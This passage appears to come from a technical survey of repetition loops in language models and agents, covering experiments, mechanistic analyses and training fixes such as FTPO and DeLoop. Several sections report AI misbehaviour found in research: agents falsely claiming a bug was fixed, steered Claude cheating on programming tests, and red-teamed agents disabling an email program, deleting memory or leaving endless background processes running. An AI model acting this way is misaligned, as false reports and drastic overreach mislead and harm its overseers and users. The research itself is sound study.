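Deleting the failed step had the worst result, although Gumaan notes that earlier work by Yang recommends it. Deletion restores the context that led to the failed call, so greedy decoding produces the same call again. A repeat rate of 80% is about the highest possible here, because the first failure in a run can't be a repeat. Deletion should work better with random sampling, because a model that makes the wrong call 70% of the time would make it three times in a row only 34% of the time.

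This comparison also weakens the claim that feedback backfires. When the harness recorded the failure instead of deleting it, repeats fell from 80% to 31%. The earlier measurements used mistakes that the models were very unlikely to make themselves, so recording those mistakes could hardly make them rarer. When an agent fails on its own, the failed call was already its first choice, and a record of the failure often changes that choice. Recording the failure seems better than deleting it, and describing it without including the exact call may be better still.

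The ban works during decoding, when the software blocks the last token of a failed call if the model has written all the tokens before it. Blocking the first token would also prevent a corrected call, which usually begins the same way. The ban reduced repetition, but the model solved no additional tasks. In the file-writing example, the model kept the faulty call and added parts of the error message to it as an extra argument. Across the runs, about 18% of the model's actions were ordinary sentences where the harness expected a call, and no change to the history will fix that problem.

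When instructed not to repeat failed calls, the model solved 14 tasks instead of 10, but repetition did not clearly fall. On matched tasks, the estimated change in repetition was −17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −44 to +12. This is probably because an instruction leaves the failed call in the context, where the model can still copy it. Gumaan also cites research showing that a prohibition can make the thing it names more likely. That explanation fits less well here, because the instruction mentioned failed calls in general and didn't quote one.

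With only 24 tasks and one very small model, the experiment could easily have missed a real reduction in repetition, and the four extra solved tasks may partly be luck. Larger models seem less affected. Within the SmolLM2 family, *G* shrank from −23.92 nats at 135 million parameters to −13.91 at 1.7 billion. A line through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan advises against relying on the 38 billion figure.

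### How often agents loop

Government AI institutes from several countries counted loops in a joint test of agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two unnamed open models on security puzzles, where the agent must find a hidden string by examining files and programs. The models had ten attempts at each puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

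A run counted as repetitive if the agent called the same tool with the same arguments at least three turns in a row. Its reasoning counted as stagnant if two consecutive plans had a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct items, such as words, that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if two plans each have eight different words and share seven of them, their similarity is 7/9, or 78%.

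| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the same call three turns in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs with stagnant plans | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed runs in which the agent gave up | under 10% | about 40% |
| Failed runs on the harder puzzles that hit the token limit | 81% | 19% |

Model F tended to give up where Model E kept going. In one run, Model E tried to stop but kept announcing, in almost identical words, that it was giving up because the system wasn't responding. Model E still did better in one comparison on the easier set of puzzles, solving 67.5% compared with 56.5% for Model F.

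These counts are approximate. The report's examples of repetition include an agent entering "HEAD NORTH" three times, which could be the right way to move through a game. The definition also excludes an agent that alternates between two failing commands. Some of the repetition may have been a reasonable response to a faulty test environment, since a keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's.

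More varied behavior did not help Model E either. The model made about 142% more distinct tool calls when the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, but its average score fell by 39%.

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) saved the histories of agents that had been repeating an action without success, gave the same histories to several models and asked each for the next action. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether that action took the history into account. The share of actions that clearly ignored it was 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35% for GPT-4o and 59% for Llama 3.1 70B. Size made little difference in the Qwen2.5 family, where the rate was 35% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 31% for the 72-billion-parameter model.

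Every history already contained a loop, so these rates measure how often a model fails to leave a loop, not how often it would enter one. They also cover only a single next action. o4-mini agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample of 160 answers.

There is little evidence about stronger agents. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one, although difficult tasks could cause both the loops and the failures. No comparable figures seem to exist for the leading agents of late 2026.

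Some loops come from the agent's program rather than the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) confirmed 68 cases in which an agent's code could keep running without a limit. One program kept asking a model for a plan until it received one in a readable format. Unlimited retries, tool calls and conversations between agents accounted for 47 of the cases. A simple cap would end these loops whatever the model did.

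### Less accurate feedback, fewer loops

An agent may also repeat itself because its failed actions leave the environment unchanged. Zenkri and Brock (2026) studied this in *Probing an Embodied LLM* using a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle whose four moving parts can block one another. The agent tries to move one part at each step and has 20 steps to free a particular part. In a simulated version, GPT-4o received a written description of the parts' positions. The researchers sometimes changed the description to show the opposite of what the last move had done.

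GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3% of runs with accurate reports. Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that level when 40% of the reports were wrong, and fell again with more errors. Repetition followed the opposite pattern. About 80% of runs with accurate reports repeated a sequence of at least three moves, and this share was about 26% lower when 40% of the reports were wrong.

Zenkri and Brock suggest that a blocked part looks the same after every failed attempt, so nothing in the context prompts the model to try a different move. A false report at least changes the context. This fits Gumaan's finding that deleting a failed step, which also leaves the context unchanged, leads the model to repeat its mistake.

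However, the evidence that loops caused the failures is weak. A run ends when the agent solves the puzzle, so successful runs have fewer moves in which a sequence could recur. The definition of a loop is also broad. An agent choosing among four parts at random for 20 steps would repeat some sequence of three moves in roughly three quarters of runs.

A test with a real robot showed a smaller effect in the same direction. OpenAI's o1 solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 runs whether it received camera images or accurate written descriptions. It reached that success rate after 11 steps with images and 15 with descriptions, although it misread the outcomes of about 22% of its moves with images and only 5% with descriptions.

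### Wasted effort

Most action loops waste time and money without doing other damage. In the tests by Seah and colleagues, failed runs typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones. With the standard prompt, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful runs averaged 28. Doubling Model E's limit to 5 million tokens barely improved its results on the harder puzzles, so most of the extra computation was wasted.

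Agents can also waste resources by continuing a requested task after they should have stopped. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email, chat, file storage and control of their own virtual computers, and twenty researchers tried for two weeks to make them fail. In one set of tests, the researchers tried to cause endless loops in agents running on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model.

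The first attempt to make an agent repeat a task indefinitely failed. The agent had to check its files until nothing changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. In the next test, each check altered the file being checked. The agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly warned that this would waste resources, but it left the programs running.

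In another test, two agents had instructions to respond to each other's messages. They exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. A single failed run by Model E often used more than 40 times as many. One of the two agents also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. The agents moved on to designing a system for coordinating their work, so the conversation wasn't very repetitive. It continued because of the instruction to reply, which could have happened without any copying of earlier text.

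People can also mistake ordinary activity for a loop. The researchers designed these tests after an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

### Harm after repeated failure

A loop can cause harm if the repeated action has an effect each time, such as sending an email or making a payment. An agent can also cause harm when it stops trying and falsely reports success. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a second set of saved histories, in which the environment had clearly shown that something was wrong. In one original run, an agent tried to fix a bug in a Python library, got the same faulty output when it ran a test, and concluded that it had fixed the bug. When other models continued such histories, 19% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's next actions and 40% of GPT-4o mini's clearly ignored the errors.

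Repeated failure might also lead a model to cheat. In 2026, Anthropic published research on representations of emotion concepts inside its Claude models. These representations can influence a model's behavior whether or not it feels anything. According to The Decoder, strengthening the representation of "desperate" made Claude more likely to cheat on programming tasks, while strengthening "calm" made it less likely. With "desperate" strengthened, Claude sometimes cheated even though its reasoning looked calm and methodical.

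Anthropic suggests that models might write less code that games the tests if training taught them not to associate failing tests with desperation. Desperation could plausibly link repeated failure to cheating, but the steering experiments changed the model's representation of desperation directly, so they don't show that a tenth failed test makes cheating more likely than a first. Researchers could check this by giving a model the same task with different numbers of failed attempts already in its history. Vaid's experiments with teams of agents don't establish this either, because those agents had seen other agents' cheats succeed.

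*Agents of Chaos* describes two agents that took drastic action after meeting an obstacle. One had promised to keep an email secret but had no tool for deleting it, so it disabled its entire email program. In the other case, a researcher complained that an agent called Ash had published people's names without permission. Ash offered to remove the researcher's name, but the researcher rejected this and each later offer as inadequate. Ash went on to delete names and other details from its memory, agreed to leave the chat server and stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Because the researcher kept pressing for larger concessions, this case shows the effect of social pressure as much as that of repeated failure.

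Preventing loops could make some kinds of harm more likely. Gumaan points out that an agent that keeps trying new actions after several failures may do more damage than one that gets stuck. Repeating a rejected command usually changes nothing, but a new command might delete a file or contact the wrong person.

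## Whether one mechanism explains the cases

Copying from the context helps explain some of these failures, but probably not all of them. It is part of why an agent repeats a failed command, and it helps keep reasoning models in their loops. But it doesn't explain why ChatGPT stopped writing "poem" when its context contained hundreds of copies of the word. There are at least three competing explanations, and each fits some cases well and others badly.

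### Four explanations

Copying has the most direct evidence. Each repetition gives induction heads another match, which explains why repetition reinforces itself even in strings of random words that are very unlikely to have appeared in the training data. Copying also explains why removing the text of a failed call did more to prevent a repeat in Gumaan's tests of agents than any change to the error message.

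A model may instead treat repetition as evidence about the text, for example that the speaker is rude. On this view every part of the model works, and it correctly predicts an unusual text that its developers don't want. In support of this account, Bigelow and colleagues could predict how many examples of a persona a model would need before adopting it.

Each further copy of repeated text may also leave less attention for the rest of the context, including the instruction or question. Late copies of a single repeated token come to resemble the first token of a new text, and Yona and colleagues traced this resemblance to the sink neurons. Both effects follow largely from how softmax attention is calculated, so they should occur to some degree in many models.

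*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models repeat themselves when they are uncertain how to continue. Text already in the context is at least plausible there, so a model with no better continuation repeats it. This could explain how a loop starts, which is hard to explain with the other accounts because the context doesn't yet contain much repetition.

### Repetition when a model runs out of facts

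Ivgi and colleagues created uncertainty by asking for more facts than exist. One prompt started a numbered list of the "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have five. They wrote 95 questions of this kind, each with at most 15 correct answers, and classified each item in a model's list as correct, invented or a repeat of an earlier item.

Under greedy decoding, small Pythia models filled much of the list with repeats, while larger ones invented more answers. Longer training also led to fewer repeats and more invented answers, as did training to follow instructions in most models. When the prompt no longer asked for 25 items, the average number of repeats still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as the Pythia models got larger, while the number of invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Raising the temperature also replaced repeats with invented answers, but the models gave fewer correct answers.

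Within a single list, models usually gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats. Ivgi and colleagues conclude that a model falls back on simpler behavior as its uncertainty grows. But part of this order follows from how they counted, since an item can be a repeat only after it has appeared once. Copying would also produce more repeats late in a list, when there are more items to copy. A cleaner test would compare lists of equal length that differ in whether they exhaust the model's knowledge.

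The pattern still occurs in newer models. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* describes a small Gemma 4 model that tried to list the 88 constellations. Its first 47 entries were mostly correct and ended with Virgo, and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". Volans is the second-to-last constellation in alphabetical order, so the model had apparently skipped many names and had almost none left to fill the last 41 places. After the researchers edited the weights of two larger Gemma models to reduce exact loops, many of the remaining failures were endless attempts to correct a fact the models couldn't recall.

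A model in a loop is nearly certain of each next token, which seems to contradict the fallback account. Ivgi and colleagues respond that uncertainty about the facts may not show in the final probabilities, because a model that has settled on repetition can be very sure of the next token. This is plausible, but it means token probabilities can't settle the question. Asking the model for facts that don't exist is a better method, because researchers know in advance that it lacks an answer.

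Ivgi and colleagues also searched the models' output for recited training text and found none. They suspect that recitation has another cause and is more common when the input is unlike anything in training. Ko and colleagues' finding that uncertainty rose before leaks is compatible with this, because their prompts were strange, whereas Ivgi and colleagues studied ordinary questions with missing answers.

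### The seven cases compared

| Case | Copying | Evidence | Crowding out | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT recites training data | No: the recited text is not in the context | No: a repeated word does not point to any particular document | Partly: it could weaken the instruction, but does not select the text | Partly: uncertainty rose before leaks, but most uncertain outputs leaked nothing |
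| A model stops repeating a word | No: each copy should make another more likely | No: each copy suggests that the next word will be the same | Yes: the instruction loses weight and late copies resemble a first token | No: the next word is nearly certain while the model repeats it |
| A reasoning model starts to loop | Partly: it can reinforce a first repeat but does not explain it | No: there is little repetition to learn from yet | Partly: words such as "Wait" gain attention, but nobody has shown that this causes loops | Yes: most models loop more on hard problems |
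| A loop continues | Yes: each copy raises the probability of the next | Partly: a text that has repeated ten times will probably repeat again | Partly: some heads attend mainly to the recent repeated text | No: the model is nearly certain of each token |
| Many examples change behavior | Partly: a looser form of copying could transfer the behavior, since the wording differs | Yes: the effect grows roughly as the theory predicts, though order should not matter and does | Partly: a refusal at the start of a prompt helps less than one in the middle | No: the model can answer properly without the examples |
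| A repeated claim changes an answer | Partly: the claimed answer is there to copy, but the effect levels off | No: further copies add no information | Yes: the question's share of attention shrinks toward zero | Partly: an answer the model only slightly prefers is easier to overturn |
| An agent repeats a failed action | Yes: removing the call's text has the largest effect | No: the error message is evidence against the call | No: one failed call in a short history is enough | Partly: an agent may have no better action to try |

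Each explanation fails in at least one case. Copying and evidence can't explain why a model stops repeating a word, because both predict that every copy makes the next one more likely. Crowding out explains that case but does little to explain why an agent repeats a call after a single failure.

### Stopping too soon and failing to stop

Divergence and loops are the hardest cases to explain together, because a model stops repeating too soon when it diverges and can't stop when it loops. The length of the repetition alone doesn't separate them. Chen and Wang repeated passages up to 200 times and found that models became very certain of the next copy. For a ten-token sentence, 200 copies make 2,000 tokens, twice as many as Yona and colleagues needed to turn a repeated word into a sink in LLaMA-2 7B.

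A more likely difference is whether the repeated tokens are identical. A late copy of "poem" resembles the word on its own, but a repeated sentence contains different words, and the average of their values doesn't match any one of them. The model can therefore still identify its position in the sentence and predict the next word.

Crowding out can explain both undercounting and overcounting when the text is a single repeated token. A model that can't track how many letters it has written may stop too early or run on, as Qwen3.5 did when Guo and colleagues asked it to copy a row of b's. But ordinary loops consist of varied sentences, so they need another explanation, most obviously copying.

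The very large numbers in a sink's vector may explain why copying doesn't keep a model writing "poem". According to Sun and colleagues, these numbers make the vector nearly the same whichever token it belongs to. If late copies of "poem" become sinks, induction heads in later layers may no longer be able to identify the word they should copy. None of these studies tested this, but researchers could measure whether induction heads stop favoring the repeated word when its sinks appear.

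### The same loop from two kinds of prompt

Mahaut and Franzon tested whether identical repeated text always has the same cause. They took the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and let Pythia-1.4B continue them with greedy decoding. When the model fell into a loop, they kept the text before the loop as a "natural" prompt. They then made a second prompt containing only the repeated passage, written twice, to give the model an example to copy. Both prompts led to the same repeated text.

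After the natural prompts, the model's confidence was high from the first copy. After the copied examples, its confidence started low and rose sharply around the second copy. Confidence ended up high in both conditions.

The researchers also estimated how much each attention head favored the token that continued the loop over the most likely token that would break it. A positive score means the head supports the loop. They label heads by layer and number, so L4H4 is head 4 in layer 4.

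| Head | After natural text | After copied examples |
|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | Peaks at the second copy, then fades | Stays strong, reaching 0.15 |
| L9H9 | Peaks at the second copy, then fades slowly | Fades faster and falls below 0 |
| L8H12 | Settles at about 0.15 | Negative |
| L10H2 | Never above 0.05 | Reaches about 0.15 |

L4H4 and L9H9 supported the loop in both conditions, while L8H12 and L10H2 each did so in only one. After natural text, most of the other heads supported the loop a little and none opposed it strongly. After copied examples, most of them had almost no effect, but a few opposed the loop, with scores as low as −0.18, and this opposition grew with each copy.

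Under top-p sampling, the model usually stayed close to the original passage when the prompt contained several copied examples, even at high thresholds, but after natural text it often repeated a different passage. One natural prompt was the title of a pirated film download. The model repeated a film title from that prompt at a threshold of 0.2 and wrote ordinary prose about superhero films at 0.6. Given the matching prompt with copied examples, it repeated the same title at every threshold tested.

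These results count against a single mechanism. The greedy output was identical in both conditions, token for token, so if one mechanism had produced it, the same heads should have supported it in both, with similar confidence. The difference in confidence is weaker evidence than the difference in heads, because Mahaut and Franzon kept only those natural prompts after which the model's top choices led into a loop. That selection partly explains the high confidence at the start.

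After natural text, the two shared heads reached their peak only when the context contained two copies, whereas the other prompts contained two copies from the start. This timing fits Mahaut and Franzon's suggestion that a loop may start in one way and then activate copying. Their suggestion also fits the evidence that what starts a loop differs from what keeps it going.

Mahaut and Franzon didn't switch off any attention heads, so they can't say whether doing so would end a loop. They tested only Pythia models from 2023, none of which was a reasoning model or had more than 6.9 billion parameters. In the 70-million-parameter model, the same two heads dominated in both conditions, so the separation may depend on model size. The largest model broadly resembled the middle one, but its results are less reliable because the researchers ran it at reduced numerical precision.

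### Switching off neurons and heads

Doan and colleagues did switch parts of a model off, and measured the effect on both repetition and learning from examples. Besides induction heads, they studied "repetition neurons", which become more active when a model starts to repeat itself. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts and compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average in the first 30 tokens of repetition:

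$$\Delta_n=\bar a_n^{\text{repetition}}-\bar a_n^{\text{normal}}$$

The neurons with the largest increase count as repetition neurons. Doan and colleagues switched off 250 of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons at a time, in the early, middle or late layers, and tested whether the model could still recognize patterns such as "XHXH" after ten examples. In a separate test, they switched off neurons or heads at the point where each of 100 texts had begun to repeat.

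| Part switched off | Change in share of patterns recognized, percentage points | Effect on repetitive text |
|---|---|---|
| Early repetition neurons | −1.7 to +0.5 | Negligible |
| Middle repetition neurons | −7.0 to −1.5 | Reduced |
| Late repetition neurons | −68.0 to −38.0 | Reduced by up to 40% |
| Top 3% of induction heads | −77.1 to −53.1 | Sharply reduced |

The ranges cover five tasks. Doan and colleagues attribute the collapse to three induction heads in their text, but to the top 3%, which is 31 heads, in their results table and conclusion.

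The loss of learning is smaller than the table suggests. Without its induction heads, the model recognized fewer patterns but was also better at rejecting random sequences, by 3 to 38 points. It had evidently become less likely to answer "pattern" for any sequence. Half the sequences contained a pattern, so overall accuracy fell by only 19 to 31 points.

Repetition neurons in late layers and induction heads affect both repetition and learning from examples, which supports the idea that both behaviors rely on a shared copying mechanism. Repetition neurons in middle layers affect repetition much more than learning from examples. Switching them off changed translation scores by less than one point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Switching off the late-layer neurons lowered scores by up to 12 points.

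When Doan and colleagues switched off both the late neurons and the induction heads, the share of patterns recognized fell by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. They propose that the heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate the neurons that reproduce it. But even if the heads and neurons worked independently, switching off both could cause a larger loss than switching off either alone.

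*Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024), which introduced the method for finding these neurons, gives mixed support for such a sequence. In Gemma-2B, repetition neurons and induction heads were partly concentrated in the same layers, but induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. In the Pythia and LLaMA models studied, their distributions across layers did not match closely.

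### Repetition features and dominant heads

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vector down into a few "features" that each usually track a recognizable topic or pattern. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that cause repetition in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

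The researchers scored each text from 0 to 1 by how much its words recurred. On questions that ask for lists, Llama-3.1-8B's answers scored 0.28. When the researchers strengthened all the repetition features they had found in layer 24, the score rose to 0.62. Strengthening the same number of random features gave a score of 0.29. Suppressing the repetition features lowered the score to 0.19.

A feature counted as a repetition feature only if strengthening it produced a score of at least 0.4, so the increase is not independent evidence. The drop after suppression is more informative, and it was clear for lists but small for ordinary questions, where Llama's score fell only from 0.19 to 0.17. The recurring features were related to names, time and mathematics, so they may reflect the kinds of text in which repetition is common rather than a general mechanism for repeating.

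Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argued that induction heads cause loops by overwhelming the rest of the model. They compared the size of these heads' contribution to the logits with that of all other heads:

$$\tau=\frac{\lVert l_{\text{induction}}\rVert}{\lVert l_{\text{induction}}\rVert+\lVert l_{\text{other}}\rVert}$$

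In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this share rose sharply when the model had to repeat a token 512 times, and stayed fairly low on ordinary benchmarks. However, one of the paper's authors withdrew it in December 2025, and its results conflict. According to the text, weakening the induction heads let the model repeat a token accurately up to 512 times, but a table appears to give the number as 118.9. The idea that induction heads dominate during repetition is plausible, but this paper is poor evidence for it.

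A strong copying account also has to explain why models often don't copy. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, gave 12 models sentences such as "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or". Repeating "France" makes sense if an earlier sentence connected France with two different plans, such as studying philosophy or mathematics there. The models generally repeated the country after such a sentence, but not after a plain list of the same countries. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, tended to copy the most recent country after a plain list.

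People behaved similarly, repeating the country 72.3% of the time in the first condition and 28.2% in the second. Boguraev and colleagues found that the models attach the surrounding context to each mention of a country, and that induction heads attend to these mentions selectively. So an earlier match doesn't automatically cause copying, and a full account of loops has to explain why context doesn't prevent copying in loops.

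### A common cause in training

The failures could still share an origin in training even if they involve different parts of a model. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes the best evidence for this, from Li and colleagues (2023), who trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by repetitiveness and found that more repetitive data led to more repetitive output. Blocking some of the attention to repeated words during training also affected how much the model repeated itself. In their view, several rival explanations reduce to whether training penalizes repetition in the data.

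Vera Zúñiga examined whether training data alone determine how prone a model is to repetition. He gave each model two random tokens, added the most probable next token, and repeated the process, showing the model only the latest two tokens each time. Four Pythia models ended up repeating one token forever from 37–80% of the starting pairs, compared with 0–5% for three GPT-Neo models trained on the same collection of text. A line break was the most common endpoint for the two larger GPT-Neo models, as it was for Pythia, but they rarely kept repeating it.

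The same data can therefore produce different tendencies, although Vera Zúñiga can't identify what causes the difference. The test also provides little evidence about loops in real use, because when the models could see 16 tokens instead of two, four of the six no longer got stuck on a single token, whichever pair they started from. The test compares finished models, so it can't refute an experiment that changed the training data and measured the result.

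Even if repetitive data cause most loops, they would not explain divergence if it results from the way attention works.

### Using one remedy on another failure

The most direct way to test whether two failures share a mechanism is to apply the remedy for one to the other. For instance, if sinks sustain loops, the patch that stops repeated words from becoming sinks should shorten the loops. If the neurons that sustain loops also make a model repeat a word on request, switching them off should make the model stop repeating "poem" sooner.

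Such a test needs controls, because a remedy may help in two cases simply by disturbing the model. Doan and colleagues found that switching off even randomly chosen heads reduced repetition somewhat. A remedy can also fail in a case that does share the mechanism, if another part of the model takes over.

Doan and colleagues came close to this test by measuring how the same change affected both loops and learning from examples. Their results suggest that the two partly share a mechanism. However, recognizing "XHXH" is much simpler than adopting a persona or a harmful behavior, so it is unclear whether the middle neurons also matter when a prompt contains many examples of misconduct.

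In his experiments, Gumaan banned an agent from writing a failed call again, a restriction similar to the penalties that break loops in text. The ban made exact repeats much rarer, but the agent did not solve more tasks. This is what one would expect if copying contributes to the repetition but the agent also lacks a better action, as the fallback account suggests.

Deleting text had opposite effects in the two settings. In *LoopGuard*, Xu and colleagues removed repeated text from the model's memory and nearly eliminated loops that ran to the output limit. When Gumaan deleted failed steps from an agent's history, exact repeats became far more common. If copying alone explained repetition, deletion should have reduced it in both cases. The difference is that deletion returned the agent to the context that had led to the failed call, while LoopGuard leaves the model with a new context.

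The sink patch offers the clearest test of whether divergence and loops are related. Yona and colleagues evaluated it on repeated words and standard benchmarks, but not on loops that a model entered by itself. If the patch prevented divergence but left the rate and length of those loops unchanged, that would be strong evidence that the two failures have different mechanisms.

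## Training and monitoring against repetition failures

Repetition penalties and LoopGuard act while a model is writing, so a developer has to run them on every output and accept their side effects. Training can make a model less likely to enter a loop. The main training method so far for loops in text is Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which changes the model's choice at the single token where a loop begins.

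### How FTPO works

FTPO began as a way to remove clichés. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, wanted to stop models from overusing certain words and phrases. In fiction, for instance, Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, adapts the method to loops under the name Antidoom:

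1. The developer gives the model hard problems at a low temperature, where loops are most common, and collects the answers.
2. A program searches the answers for a passage that repeats at least four times in a row and covers at least 60 characters.
3. The program finds the first token of the first repeat, where the model starts to copy itself. This is the rejected token.
4. From the model's other likely tokens at that position, the program keeps up to 20 as chosen tokens.
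5. Training raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one and holds the rest of the vocabulary in place.

In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, a small model from Liquid AI, the most common rejected token was "the", at 11.4%, followed by "So" at 4.5%, "Alternatively" at 3.2% and "Wait" at 2.6%. Liquid AI evens out these frequencies before training because suppressing such common words too strongly damages reasoning.

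The developers of the Arabic-centric Jais 3 models published the exact settings they used. Let $z$ be the model's logits at the position where the loop begins, $r$ the rejected token, $C$ the set of chosen tokens, and $\Delta_c=z_c-z_r$ the lead of a chosen token over the rejected one. The first part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}w_c\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{\,2-\Delta_c}\right)$$

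The weight $w_c$ is $(2-\Delta_c)/2$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A chosen token adds 3.05 to the sum when its logit is 1 below the rejected token's, and 0.66 when it is 1 above. When its logit is 2 above, the chosen token is 7.4 times as probable as the rejected token and adds nothing, so training stops adjusting choices it has already corrected.

The second part keeps the model close to its original logits, $z^{\text{ref}}$:

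$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tether}}=0.4\,\underset{v\notin T}{\text{mean}}\,(z_v-z_v^{\text{ref}})^2+0.05\,\underset{v\in T}{\text{mean}}\,\max\!\left(|z_v-z_v^{\text{ref}}|-0.5,\;0\right)^2$$

Here $T$ contains the rejected and chosen tokens. Their logits can move by 0.5 without any penalty, while any change to another token's logit adds to the loss. The formula uses logits because probabilities must add up to 1. Lowering the probability of one very probable token raises the probabilities of all the others, and a penalty on probabilities would then change unrelated logits to compensate.

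Developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, more often than FTPO. DPO allows only one preferred answer per example and has a single setting to limit how far the model changes. In the tests on clichés, FTPO removed 83–92% of Gemma's overused phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. DPO removed 80–82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points on a 100-point scale.

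Pipis and colleagues propose that a model loops because it can't tell which of several next steps is useful. If so, FTPO can make restating a fact less likely than any of those steps, but it doesn't teach the model which step is right, so the model still has to guess.

### FTPO on small and large models

Liquid AI reports that the share of looping answers fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in LFM2.5-2.6B and, under greedy decoding, from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B. Benchmark scores also rose for both models, which the company attributes entirely to the reduction in loops. This explanation is plausible because the training examples contain no new mathematics or code.

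The usual advice is to run reasoning models at a moderate temperature. At least in these two models, a higher temperature seems to have helped mainly by preventing loops. Before the training, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. After it, both models did best close to greedy decoding.

Liquid AI stops training when the chosen tokens have overtaken the rejected one in about 35% of cases, and warns that further training often creates new loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* reports the same problem in a separate FTPO run on Qwen3.5-4B. The model looped on none of 400 test prompts when training stopped early, but on 26 after a full pass through the training data, and its scores also fell sharply on six of seven benchmarks. Liquid AI also found that several short rounds can work better than one, because removing the most common loops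 reveals others that begin with different tokens.

The developers of Jais 3 applied FTPO to all six of their models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. It came after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and before reinforcement learning. Each model learned from about 11,000 of its own loops. *Jais 3* gives the loop rates on 3,061 new prompts, averaged over temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

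| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After FTPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 8.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

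Supervised fine-tuning made every model loop more, which fits the view that loops come from imperfect imitation. FTPO then reduced looping to below its level before fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did not bring the loops back. In the 7-billion-parameter model, FTPO also raised the average score on Arabic benchmarks by about two points.

These rates count only exact repetition, and the same detector that found the training examples also measured the result. A model could learn to avoid the repetition the detector recognizes and still repeat itself in ways it misses. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-4B, Antidoom's detector found loops in 181 of the original model's 400 answers and in none after FTPO. But after FTPO, the answers to 113 of those 181 prompts still ran to the token limit, while the other 68 ended by themselves. Over all 400 prompts, the number of answers that ended by themselves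 roughly doubled, from 95 to 189, which is a large improvement but much smaller than the drop in detected loops would lead one to expect.

FTPO also needs many examples of loops. When the same researchers tried it on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, they collected only 2,080 examples, and the model looped in 18 of 96 test answers both before and after training.

### Training agents on their own repeated calls

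*DeLoop* (October 2026) applies a similar idea to tool calls. It counts a call as a loop if the agent has made it before with the same arguments and gets the same result. A repeated call that returns something new doesn't count, so an agent can still check whether a file has changed.

DeLoop builds training pairs from agents' runs, each with a rejected action and a chosen action for the same context. In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It asked for the next unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. It marked the server later in the run. DeLoop used the repeated search as the rejected action and the marking as the chosen one, both in the context that preceded the repeated search. The method needs no human labels or information about whether a run succeeded, and 82.6% of the training pairs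 came from runs that failed.

DeLoop trains on these pairs with DPO. If $x$ is the context, $y^+$ the chosen action, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model and $\pi_0$ its original version, the loss for a pair is

$$\ell=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, and β is a constant. The loss depends only on the gap between the two actions, so the model can reduce it by making the rejected action less likely, without making the chosen one more likely. That is what happened. In one training run, the average log-probability of the repeated action fell from −40.6 to −132.6, and that of the better action also fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1.

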